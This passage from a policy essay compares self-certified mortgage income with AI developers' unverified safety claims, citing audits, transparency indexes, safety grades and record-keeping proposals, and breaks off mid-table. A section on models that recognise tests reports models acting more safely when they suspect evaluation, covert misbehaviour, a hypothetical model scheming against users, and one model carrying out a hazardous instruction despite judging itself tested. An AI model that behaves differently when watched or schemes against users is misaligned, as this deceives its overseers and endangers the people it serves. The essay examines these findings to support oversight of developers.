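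Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and its sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample of all such claims, the true share of verifiable ones could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. A larger study for the same conference, Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, gives the result some support. Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public project that compares language models. He judged 38.1% of all claims well supported, but only 26.3% of safety claims. Another 28.1% of safety claims had no adequate support. These safety percentages don't measure quite the same thing as Chaudhury's, because a claim can have decent support without giving readers everything they need to check it.

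Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, describe the information outsiders lack when they try to check a developer's safety claims. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 94% of harmful requests. To check this, an outsider needs the requests, the exact version of the model and the rules for deciding what counted as a refusal. The rules can matter a great deal, because if the model warns the user that a request is dangerous and then answers half of it, one scorer might record a refusal and another a failure. Developers typically withhold the requests and the instructions they gave to scorers.

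Developers publish even less evidence for more serious claims. A developer may report that outside experts tested its model and found no dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons. To check this, readers would need to know how the experts ran the test and how much help would have counted as dangerous, and developers almost never publish either. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that AI safety has reversed the usual scientific practice, in which more important claims need more open evidence. Their paper is a position paper, so this comparison rests on their judgement rather than a count of claims.

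Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a set of questions about making a pathogen, with a model's best answers, might help someone make it. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose that approved reviewers see such material in confidence.

The paper illustrates the limits of outside checking with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the more open releases. When Anthropic released the model in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and the research centre CETaS published their own evaluations. Outsiders therefore had some independent evidence about the model, but they could not reproduce Anthropic's safety findings because the company had blacked out important parts of the risk assessment and relied heavily on internal methods.

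*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. If a model was trained on the test questions, its score may reflect memory instead of ability, and without that disclosure a reader can't tell how much to discount it.

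Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before. Part of the measured fall may be because *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) set a higher standard for several questions. The index has the same weakness as the White House scores. Seven of the companies supplied their own transparency reports, and companies earn points for disclosing information whether or not anyone has confirmed it.

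### Opportunity and actual deception

A claim that outsiders cannot check may still be true. The study would have produced the same 21% whether all of the roughly 48 claims that Chaudhury could not directly verify were accurate or half of them were false. Research of this kind measures how much opportunity developers have to mislead, but not how often they do.

The mortgage evidence suggests that the opportunity to exaggerate does not by itself show how much people exaggerate. Among New Century's borrowers, employees and the self-employed had the same opportunity to state a false income, but the employees apparently exaggerated much more. To measure exaggeration by AI developers in the same way, researchers would need test records to compare with the published claims.

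A verifiable claim may still be false. A developer can publish enough detail for others to rerun a test, but they might never do so. Even an honest, repeatable test can mislead because, as Vishwarupe and colleagues point out, some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Rerunning the test would then reproduce the misleading result.

Unverifiable safety claims are a problem for customers and regulators even if most of them are true, because they cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, just as buyers in Akerlof's model cannot tell good used cars from bad ones. Public documents alone also cannot settle accusations that a developer misled people or broke its own rules, such as those in California's lawsuit against OpenAI and those from the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

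### Grades for developers' conduct

Some assessments grade companies' broader behaviour as well as their documents. The most recent is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. The table compares the companies' scores with those in the previous edition, from December 2025. An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2.

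| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D− |
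| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | D− |

The three leading companies barely moved, while xAI and DeepSeek fell a long way. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

The index can detect changes to companies' promises, including changes they announced openly. The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) attributes this kind of retreat to competition, because when one company relaxes its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

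The experts also concluded that leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had reassured the public about safety in ways that did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is evidence about how far to trust their statements, but it doesn't show that any particular test result was false. The experts worked from public material and the companies' own survey answers, so they could not check a system card against the records behind it.

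The grades also depend on who gives them. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its panel includes founders of advocacy groups. It publishes only the average grades, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. Different methods can produce different rankings. Stelling and colleagues, who looked only at written commitments, ranked Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index ranks Meta well behind.

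Companies that shared less information generally received lower overall grades. But information sharing is itself part of the overall grade, and the experts had less evidence of good practice from companies that published little. A low grade could therefore reflect poor safety work, unreported good work or both. The pattern does not establish that the companies with the worst practices are hiding them, although the theory of disclosure predicts that they would.

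## Where the comparison between loans and AI safety holds and fails

The lending evidence is useful for judging AI safety claims only to the extent that the two situations are alike. The table compares them on five points.

| Point | Mortgage lending | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from overstating | A larger loan | An earlier release and more customers | Mostly |
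| Private knowledge | Borrowers know their own income | Developers can be wrong about their own models | Partly |
| Outside record | The tax authority has one | Nobody has one for a model's safety | Only for claims about work done |
| Numbers | Hundreds of thousands of borrowers | A handful of developers | No |
| Losses | Frequent, and visible within months | Possibly rare and enormous, and mostly borne by outsiders | No |

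### The gain from overstating

AI developers who overstate their safety work gain time, much as borrowers who overstated their income got a larger loan for a little extra interest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this indirectly, since players in a simplified race made unsafe choices when they fell behind. The experiment can't show how strong the pressure is on real AI companies, because the players weren't running one.

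A borrower always wants the income figure to look high, but a developer wants different readers to form different impressions of the same ability. For example, customers want a model that is good at finding security flaws, but criminals could use it to do harm. The developer therefore benefits from making the ability look impressive in its advertising and limited in its safety report. Wan and colleagues make the related point that companies publish capability results because these help to sell models, while reporting risks could expose the companies to lawsuits.

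Regulators can therefore compare two statements by the same company, which mortgage lenders could not do. If a developer advertises a model as an expert programmer but says in its system card that the model is little help to hackers, a regulator should ask why the two descriptions differ. The developer may have a good answer, such as safeguards that block harmful requests, but should have to give it.

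### What a developer knows about its own model

An employee can read their salary off a payslip, so if they state a much higher income on a loan application, they are almost certainly lying. An AI developer knows which tests it ran but can only estimate what its model can do, so it may report in good faith that the model is safe and be wrong.

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating Claims About AI* that companies may overstate what a model can do, intentionally or not, by testing narrow tasks and then making broad claims. Their main example is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score shows that a model can answer such questions, but some developers have presented it as evidence of general scientific reasoning.

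Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder than showing that it has one. If a model breaks into a computer during a test, the testers know that it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools or instructions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

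In one set of cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. A developer that had published the 5% result would have been honest, but its readers would have badly underestimated the model's abilities.

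Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle rule out misuse by people, if the testers were better than any attacker at drawing out a model's abilities. Developers can give testers an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training, but attackers gain the same advantage if they steal the model's weights. Ruling out harm by a model that acts on its own is harder, because it might use abilities that no tester had found.

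### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a borrower's salary, which stays the same when a lender checks it, a model's behaviour may change when the model recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence of this from AI developers. In one programming test, Anthropic found internal signs that its model recognised the test in about 26% of the problems, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Recognition alone doesn't prove that a model behaves differently. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research examined this more directly and found that a model misbehaved covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being tested.

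Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as

differential = rate of a behaviour in tests − rate in ordinary use.

In one invented example, a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is below 10%. If the rate in ordinary use is actually 25%, 20 percentage points higher than in tests, the claim is false even though the test result was accurate.

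They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the differential. If half of the trials look like tests and half look like ordinary use, a model that behaves safely only in the trials that look like tests will score 50%. So will a model that behaves safely half the time in both kinds of trial. Running more trials will not distinguish the two models, so the tester has to report results for each kind of trial separately.

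This problem weakens some safety claims more than others. If a model does something dangerous in a test, that still shows it can. Estimates of how often it will do so in ordinary use become less reliable. Claims that bad behaviour stays below some limit are weakened most, especially for behaviour such as deception that a model may suppress when it recognises a test. For some tests, nobody can construct a realistic equivalent from ordinary use, so the size of the difference in behaviour between the two remains unknown.

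Vishwarupe and colleagues relied on what the developers chose to publish and did not measure the differential themselves. Their method also requires someone to decide what counts as ordinary use, and they warn that the method would lose its value if the developer alone decided.

More recently, *SayDo* (2026) found a similar pattern when testing how safely models control simulated robots. In hazardous tasks, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where its written reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Two other models also acted unsafely less often when they seemed to suspect a test. Suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour, because the tasks that aroused suspicion may have differed from the rest. In one run, a model concluded that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be the correct response, but carried out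 the hazardous instruction anyway.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Better-designed tests may help, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise them.

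Policy therefore needs to address honest mistakes as well as lies. An inspector who compares a system card with the developer's records can find an invented result, but will miss an honest mistake that appears in both. To find such mistakes, someone has to test the model again, with more effort or different methods. Developers should also claim no more than their evidence supports. For example, a developer usually cannot know that a model is incapable of something, but can accurately report that its testers spent 200 hours and did not get the model to do it.

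### Records that somebody else keeps

A lender can check an employee's income because the employer has already reported it to the tax authority for a purpose unrelated to the loan. People who misstate their income to the tax authority usually understate it. The tax record is therefore a good check on mortgage applications that exaggerate income.

No authority has a similar record of how safe an AI model is. But many claims in a system card are about what the developer did, and that work leaves evidence. If a developer reports a month of testing, there should be test logs, computing bills and messages between staff. The comparison with lending works fairly well for these claims, except that the developer holds most of the evidence. An outside tester is the closest equivalent to the employer in the mortgage case, since it has its own account of what happened.

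That account is of little use to the public if the developer can suppress it. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies they studied had committed to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes arrangements ranging from publishing nothing to publishing detailed reports. In one, the developer may block the findings but must still disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Readers would then know that findings existed and could treat their absence as bad news, as buyers do in disclosure theory when a seller withholds information.

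Mortgage lenders only had to request a record that already existed, but AI regulators will have to make sure someone creates one. They could, for instance, require outside testers to keep their own copies of test logs. Even complete logs would only prove what the tests found, which may differ from how the model behaves in use.

### Signs of adverse selection among a few developers

Errors about individual borrowers largely cancel out across hundreds of thousands of loans, but nine AI companies are too few for errors about individual developers to cancel out. However, a regulator can examine all nine, and journalists and employees watch them far more closely than anyone watched a typical borrower.

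With so few companies, adverse selection would appear in which schemes they accept, which models they let outsiders test and which results they publish. So far there is no good evidence that weaker developers choose less demanding schemes. The table lists the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades alongside three schemes. One is a pledge that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026. It calls for internal controls and independent audits, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no means of enforcing it. The EU signatures come from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

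| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | EU Code of Practice | White House pledge | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | D+ | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | D− | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | D− | No | No | No |
| xAI | F | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No | Yes |

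Meta fits the theory best. It has a poor grade, refused the Code, which has a regulator behind it, and signed a pledge with no enforcement. But Euronews (2025) reported that Meta objected to the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act, and a company with nothing to hide could object on the same grounds. Meta must also still comply with the Act despite refusing the Code.

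Other companies fit the comparison less well. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, which a company with weak safety work would have most reason to avoid, and rejected the rest as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Mistral has the lowest score in the index but signed the Code and, as Stanciuc reports, the Paris Call. Google has one of the three best grades but did not sign the Paris Call.

Five of the nine companies accepted the safety chapter of the EU's Code, including the three with the best grades. If grades and signatures were unrelated, all three would still have accepted it by chance about one time in eight. The grades were also published a year after the Code, and three of the four companies that didn't accept the chapter are Chinese and may have had reasons unrelated to safety. Later signatories of the 2023 White House pledges published less evidence of keeping them, but this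 doesn't show whether safer companies are more likely to sign, because every company compared had signed.

A developer's choice of pledge also reveals less than a borrower's choice of loan. A borrower who took a low-documentation loan gave up the cheaper alternative, whereas a developer can sign every pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three in the table, so we can infer little about a company from its signing a weak pledge unless it has also refused a stronger one.

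Theory does not settle who will join a voluntary scheme. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses advantageous selection, in which cautious people buy insurance and overconfident people go without. Similarly, a demanding safety scheme might attract careful developers, so that its members looked better than average while the developers that most needed checking stayed out.

The evidence about which models and results developers share is also inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a widening gap between the systems that developers use internally and those available to outside researchers. A developer could submit a safer model for testing and keep a more dangerous one to itself, but outsiders lack the data to establish how often this happens. Wan and colleagues found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) both tested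 for risks before release and reported the results at release. Only IBM published a risk test that outsiders could reproduce. Companies that did not report results did not necessarily have bad ones to hide.

Regulators don't need to prove adverse selection before acting to prevent it. Adverse selection requires a choice between lax and strict arrangements, and there are few enough frontier developers for a government to remove that choice by applying the same checks to all of them.

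### Losses that come too late to teach anyone

New Century could see within two years that about 5% of its borrowers had fallen sixty days behind on payments. A lender with 1,000 loans of each kind can easily tell a 5% delinquency rate from a 10% rate, because about 50 loans will be delinquent in one group and 100 in the other. Rising house prices only delayed this information.

A rare catastrophe gives far less warning than loan defaults do. If each release by a careful developer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and each release by a careless one had a 1 in 100 chance, then after 20 releases the careful developer would have a 98% chance of a clean record and the careless one an 82% chance. Both would probably look equally safe, even though the careless developer is ten times as dangerous. Even 100 releases without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of almost 3%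 per release.

The two cases also differ in who bears the losses. Mortgage investors lost money on securities they had chosen to buy, and could have demanded a higher return or better information, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have had no dealings with the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace to its source.

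Regulators therefore can't wait for losses to reveal which safety claims were false, as lenders eventually could. They have to check important claims before release and learn from smaller failures afterwards. An incident such as the Hugging Face break-in can warn of a catastrophe, roughly as a missed payment can warn of a foreclosure. Missed payments are useful to lenders because every one is counted, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that there is too little incident reporting and monitoring to judge how well developers' safety practices work.

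### The case for trusting reputation

A defender of self-attestation could argue that borrowers are a poor model for AI developers. A borrower might apply for one mortgage in ten years and could usually get another after being caught in a lie. A developer releases new models every few months to the same customers and governments, and could lose billions of dollars in business if caught. Millions of people use its product every day, researchers look for faults, and its employees can go to the press. Duball reports that President Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" when he announced the September pledge.

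The lending evidence partly supports this argument. Self-employed borrowers, who might need another low-documentation loan, apparently exaggerated less than employees did, and the correspondents in *Liar's Loan?* seem to have protected their reputation with the bank. But the correspondents' low-documentation borrowers still did far worse than the bank's files predicted, so the bank's long relationship with the correspondents was no substitute for checking the borrowers. Repeated dealings with the same banks gave the rating agencies a reason to raise ratings.

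Customers can't punish a developer for a danger they never notice, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Employees may know more, but their warnings can reach the public late. Duball cites a September 2026 *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the July Hugging Face break-in.

A company also shares its reputation with its competitors. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which gives each company a reason to leave the effort to others. Lenox draws on studies of Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies set up after a deadly 1984 accident in Bhopal, India, damaged the industry's reputation. Companies had to accept the programme's safety codes to belong to their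 trade association. But according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the programme had no effective outside inspection and no way to punish companies that ignored the codes.

The argument from reputation is therefore strongest for claims that customers or researchers can quickly disprove, such as how accurately a model answers questions. Regulators with few staff can leave many of those claims to the market. They have more reason to check developers' claims about dangerous abilities, internal models and unpublished tests, because false ones could go unnoticed for years.

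## Documentation requirements

A mortgage applicant meets a duty to state their income by writing $90,000 on a form. A duty to document it also requires the lender to have a tax return or payslip on file showing that amount. SB 53 and the EU rules mostly require AI developers to make statements, and SB 53 does not require them to keep the test results behind their claims.

### The American ability-to-repay rule

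After the mortgage crisis, Congress required lenders to verify the borrower incomes they rely on. The statute, the U.S. Code's *Minimum standards for residential mortgage loans*, gives fraudulent reporting as a reason for these checks and lists the tax forms, payroll receipts and bank records lenders may use. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, implemented the statute through a detailed rule that took effect in January 2014. Under the CFPB's *Minimum standards for transactions secured by a dwelling* (2024), part of Regulation Z, a lender may not make a mortgage unless it first determines, reasonably and in good faith, that the borrower can repay it.

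The lender must consider eight things:

1. the borrower's income or assets, apart from the house itself
2. their current job, if the lender is counting on their wages
3. the monthly payment on the loan
4. the payment on any second loan taken out at the same time, if the lender knows or has reason to know of it
5. property taxes, insurance and similar costs
6. other debts, alimony and child support
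7. the share of income that goes to debts, or the money left after paying them
8. credit history

Several of these requirements address practices from the 2000s. A lender can no longer approve a borrower who can't afford the payments just because it expects to recover its money by selling the house. It must also count the second loan, which many lenders left out of their data. For most adjustable loans, it has to calculate the payment at the normal interest rate, even if the borrower starts on a lower one. For example, the payment on a 30-year loan of $300,000 is about $1,265 a month at an introductory rate of 3% and $1,799 at a normal rate of 6%, and the borrower needs enough income to pay the higher amount.

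The lender must then check this information against reasonably reliable third-party records, generally ones prepared or reviewed by someone other than the borrower, lender or broker. To verify income, the lender can get a transcript directly from the tax authority, or use payslips, bank statements, employers' records or receipts from a cheque-cashing shop. The builder with a low taxable income can therefore still get a loan by showing bank statements, but not by just stating an income.

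A copy of a filed tax return also counts, although the borrower supplied the numbers, presumably because overstating income on a tax return means paying more tax. If a borrower lists a debt that is missing from their credit report, the lender may accept the debt as stated without checking it, since a borrower gains nothing by inventing debts on a mortgage application. Both exceptions fit Townsend's theory that checks should focus on claims that benefit the person making them.

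The rule lets lenders decide how much risk to accept. When it issued the rule, the CFPB (2013) explained that lenders need not follow any particular underwriting model. A regulator could similarly let AI developers design their own tests but require them to keep records of what they did.

### Safer treatment for simpler loans

Lenders get more legal protection if they make a "qualified mortgage". Such a loan usually lasts no more than 30 years, has no interest-only period or large final payment, and has capped fees, at 3% of the loan for most larger loans. The lender must still verify the borrower's income and debts. If the interest rate is normally less than 1.5 percentage points above the market rate for good borrowers, the law treats the lender as having met its duty to check that the borrower can repay. At higher rates, the borrower can challenge this in court by showing that, given their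 income and debts when the loan was made, it left them too little to live on.

A more expensive loan can gain the full protection after three years if the borrower has been thirty days late no more than twice and never sixty days late. The lender must generally keep the loan for those three years, though it may sell it once, provided the loan is not put into a securitised pool. This gives the lender a reason to care whether the borrower's records are true, because it bears the loss if the borrower defaults early.

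A lender that breaks the rule can owe the borrower damages, including finance charges and fees the borrower has paid. The borrower normally has three years to sue, but can also raise the violation later as a defence against foreclosure, even if an investor owns the loan. Investors therefore have a reason to ask for the loan file before they buy. The CFPB requires lenders to keep evidence of compliance for three years after the loan closes.

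The rule makes transcripts from the tax authority optional, so forged documents like those at Ameriquest could still get a loan approved.

Britain also ended self-certified mortgages in 2014. Financial Conduct Authority rules that took effect that April require lenders to obtain evidence of income rather than rely on the borrower's own declaration. Self-employed people, who had often used these mortgages, now have to show accounts, tax records or similar evidence.

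### Effects on credit and defaults

The CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019) reviewed the effects of the American rule, which lenders had warned would shut out good borrowers. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Issues Analyses of Qualified Mortgage Rule* (2019), the review found negligible effects on access to credit and on its cost, although most of the lenders surveyed had changed their business models.

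News reports differ on whether the CFPB's mortgage rule reduced lending to borrowers with high debts relative to their incomes. American Banker's *CFPB mortgage rule didn't cost industry much, agency says* reports that these borrowers kept their access to credit because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loosened their requirements. But *CFPB Report Raises Questions about Non-QMs, DTIs, Servicing and More* (Ivey and Yang, 2019) reports that the rule reduced lending to them somewhat. Both could be right if lending fell mainly for borrowers whose loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would not buy. Either way, the two companies' decisions softened the rule's effect, so a strict documentation rule without a similar alternative for borrowers might reduce their access to credit more.

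The rule's effect on defaults is harder to measure. Low-documentation lending had collapsed when investors stopped buying the loans, years before the rule took effect in 2014, and house prices were rising again by then. Defaults could therefore have fallen after 2014 without the rule. Better evidence that requiring documents deters borrowers from overstating their income comes from loans made before the crisis. Blackburn and Vermilyea found no clear overstatement on government-insured loans from that period that required proof of income.

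### A Danish test of outside records

Tax returns allow a cleaner comparison, because the same form contains some income that only the taxpayer knows about and some that an employer or bank has already reported. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a field experiment by the Danish tax authority. The authority selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 filers, thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

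The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers, banks and other third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Third parties report most Danish income, so evasion was modest overall.

Random selection made the audited half representative of taxpayers, but nobody randomly assigned people to be employees or self-employed. People who are willing to cheat might choose work that makes cheating easier, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of outside reports. The letters threatening future audits help with this problem. Kleven and colleagues found that past audits and these threats increased self-reported income but did not affect income reported by third parties, as one would expect if outside reports had already removed nearly all the opportunity to cheat.

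Employers usually gain nothing by helping an employee evade tax, but a small firm that pays its only worker partly in cash might agree to leave some wages unreported. Auditors can also miss cash income that left no record, so the gap between the two kinds of income may be larger than the audits showed.

A cloud company's log of computing time would give an AI regulator better evidence that a developer tested a model for a month than another fifty pages in the system card would.

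### What the Paycheck Protection Program gained and lost

Documents take time to collect, and sometimes delay does harm. In April 2020, when the pandemic had closed much of the economy, the US government offered small businesses loans that they would not have to repay if they spent the money mainly on wages. Under this Paycheck Protection Program, private lenders made the loans and the Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed them in full. GAO's *Paycheck Protection Program* (2021), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that lenders could rely on borrowers' certification that they were eligible and would spend the money properly. Lenders had to do only a limited review of documents to check the loan amount.

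The program began on 3 April, and its first $349 billion ran out in less than two weeks, as CFO notes. By the end of May 2021, lenders had made more than 11.8 million loans worth about $800 billion. They could hardly have done full income checks at that pace.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, looked for signs of false applications. They had four main warning signs:

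- a business that did not appear in official registers
- several loans to one home address
- unusually high pay per employee for the industry and area
- a number of jobs that differed greatly from the number the same business gave another government program

*Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (Griffin, 2022), a summary for Congress based on an earlier version of the paper, reports 1.41 million questionable loans worth $64.2 billion. That is about 12% of the 11.5 million loans studied and 8% of the money. With looser criteria, the amount rose to $117.3 billion. In one case, 938 borrowers in downtown Chicago each received $20,000 for "miscellaneous crop farming".

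A warning sign does not prove fraud, since a family may run two honest businesses from one house and a skilled worker may earn far more than the local average. The signs also miss borrowers who gave plausible figures but did not need the money. McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that some online lenders attacked the researchers' data and methods and pressed their university to stop the study's release. But seven further measures supported the main four. For example, borrowers with warning signs were more likely to have a felony record.

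The need for speed explains only part of the problem. Suspicious lending by online lenders was four times as high at the end of the program as at the start, even though the emergency was less acute and the SBA had added compliance checks for 2021 applications. Square and Intuit, two online lenders with established customers, had some of the lowest rates of suspicious loans, so lenders could be both quick and careful. Many of the others had little reason to be careful, because they earned a fee on each loan and the government bore the losses. Congress also promised lenders, retroactively, that they could rely on what applicants certified. Mortgage lenders, by contrast, can be liable under the ability-to-repay rule if they don't check.

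The government had a second chance to check when borrowers asked it to forgive their loans. Griffin told Congress that it was forgiving more than 90% of suspicious loans, and that prosecutors had brought cases over fewer than one in 10,000. GAO later found further signs of fraud by matching loans against the National Directory of New Hires, a government database of employment records that the SBA could not use. The SBA's own analysis contributed to its refusal to forgive $4.7 billion in loans.

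Enforcement has since grown. CBS News' *Vance announces about 870,000 people suspected of defrauding COVID-era programs* (2026) reports that the government has barred the suspects from future federal loans. Officials linked the suspensions to an estimated $39 billion, according to IANS's *US suspends 870,000 borrowers over suspected fraud* (2026). The suspensions came more than six years after the first loans. They are based on suspicion, so the $39 billion is not a total of proven fraud.

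Self-certification got money out quickly, but some of the most useful evidence was already in other government records, and automatically checking claims against them might have stopped many false ones with little delay. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer release an urgent security fix on the basis of self-attestation and collect the records afterwards. Collecting records afterwards would be a poor rule for a model with dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread.

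### Records that AI developers could keep

Four kinds of record could support a developer's claims about its safety work.

| Record | Who creates it | What it can show | How a developer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw test logs: each instruction, answer and computer command, with the time | Testing software run by the developer or an outside tester | What the model did in a particular run | Delete entries, or hand over only the runs that went well |
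| Computing records: which machines ran, when and for how long | A cloud company, or the developer if it owns the machines | Whether enough work took place to match the claim | Label other work as testing; change the logs on its own machines |
| Dated decisions: minutes, emails and signed approvals | Managers and safety staff | Who knew of a problem, and when they approved the release | Backdate a document, write vague minutes or settle the matter in conversation |
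| Incident files: alerts, reports and repairs | Security staff, monitoring software and sometimes victims | What went wrong and how staff responded | Call the incident minor, or never open a file |

Computing records held by a cloud company most resemble an employer's wage report, because the company creates them for billing. They can show that machines ran for 300 hours, for example, but not what the model did. Some cloud companies have invested in the developers that rent their machines, so they are less independent than a typical employer. Raw logs contain far more detail, but the developer usually controls them.

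A developer can make its logs harder to alter without being noticed by recording a hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single letter produces a different string. If the developer sends the hash to a regulator on the day of the test, it can keep the log secret and still prove a year later that nobody has edited it since. The hash doesn't prove that the log was accurate, or that the developer sent one for every test.

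Omissions need a different remedy. A developer could register each test before running it and number the runs in order. If it then submitted runs 1 to 40 without run 17, a regulator would know to ask for the missing run. The regulator could also compare the logs with the cloud company's bill. It would still not see tests that the developer ran elsewhere and never registered.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on record-keeping in other dangerous industries. Aviation software has to follow the DO-178C standard, which requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life so that an inspector can trace a safety requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checked it. Kierans and colleagues also want AI developers to record how they traded one risk against another and why. A record made at the time would show whether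 managers released a model because a test had gone well or despite its result.

An organisation can keep its paperwork in order and still ignore danger. Research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster found that formal procedures coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. An AI company could likewise collect a signature at every stage of testing while discouraging staff from writing down their doubts.

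Developers may object that detailed records would give opponents material for lawsuits. Kierans and colleagues reply that American courts judge negligence by whether a company acted reasonably, so a careful company can use its records to defend itself. That is probably true of a company that acted on its test results, but a company that found a danger and released the model anyway would have been safer in court without the record. The companies with the worst conduct therefore have the most to gain from keeping few records, which is a reason to make record-keeping compulsory.

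### A list of every change to a safety framework

Developers already publish documents that show how their safety frameworks have changed. Zhu proposes that they list each material change to a commitment and state whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. For example, a company that stopped promising a month of outside testing would have to list that promise and mark it as weaker.

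SB 53 requires a company to justify a revision, but not to identify every promise the revision affected. The EU Code asks for a changelog that describes how and why the framework changed, but one line about making safeguards "less prescriptive" might satisfy that. Zhu found many changes that companies had not fully explained, so neither duty is specific enough.

A redline, which marks every insertion and deletion, would automatically meet Zhu's proposed duty. Zhu tested this on a small Anthropic revision with five material changes. The redline showed all five, while the two written summaries published with it did not fully identify two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

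Redlines have weaknesses too. They mark a corrected comma as clearly as a deleted promise, and the one Zhu tested left the direction of two changes unclear. A reader would do best with both a redline and a list, because the redline would show anything the list left out.

Old versions also have to remain available. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance document whose changelog describes four versions, but it has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them. The EU's AI Office could compare versions without any new law, because companies that signed the Code must send it each framework update within five business days.

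The list would take little work to produce, since the company's staff wrote the changes and have both texts. But it would only help the public see what the company had promised. Checking whether the company kept its promise would still require records of its conduct.

### Evidence for one safety claim

If a system card states that "the model was tested in a sealed environment under constant monitoring", it makes at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

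| Words in the claim | Records that would support them | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
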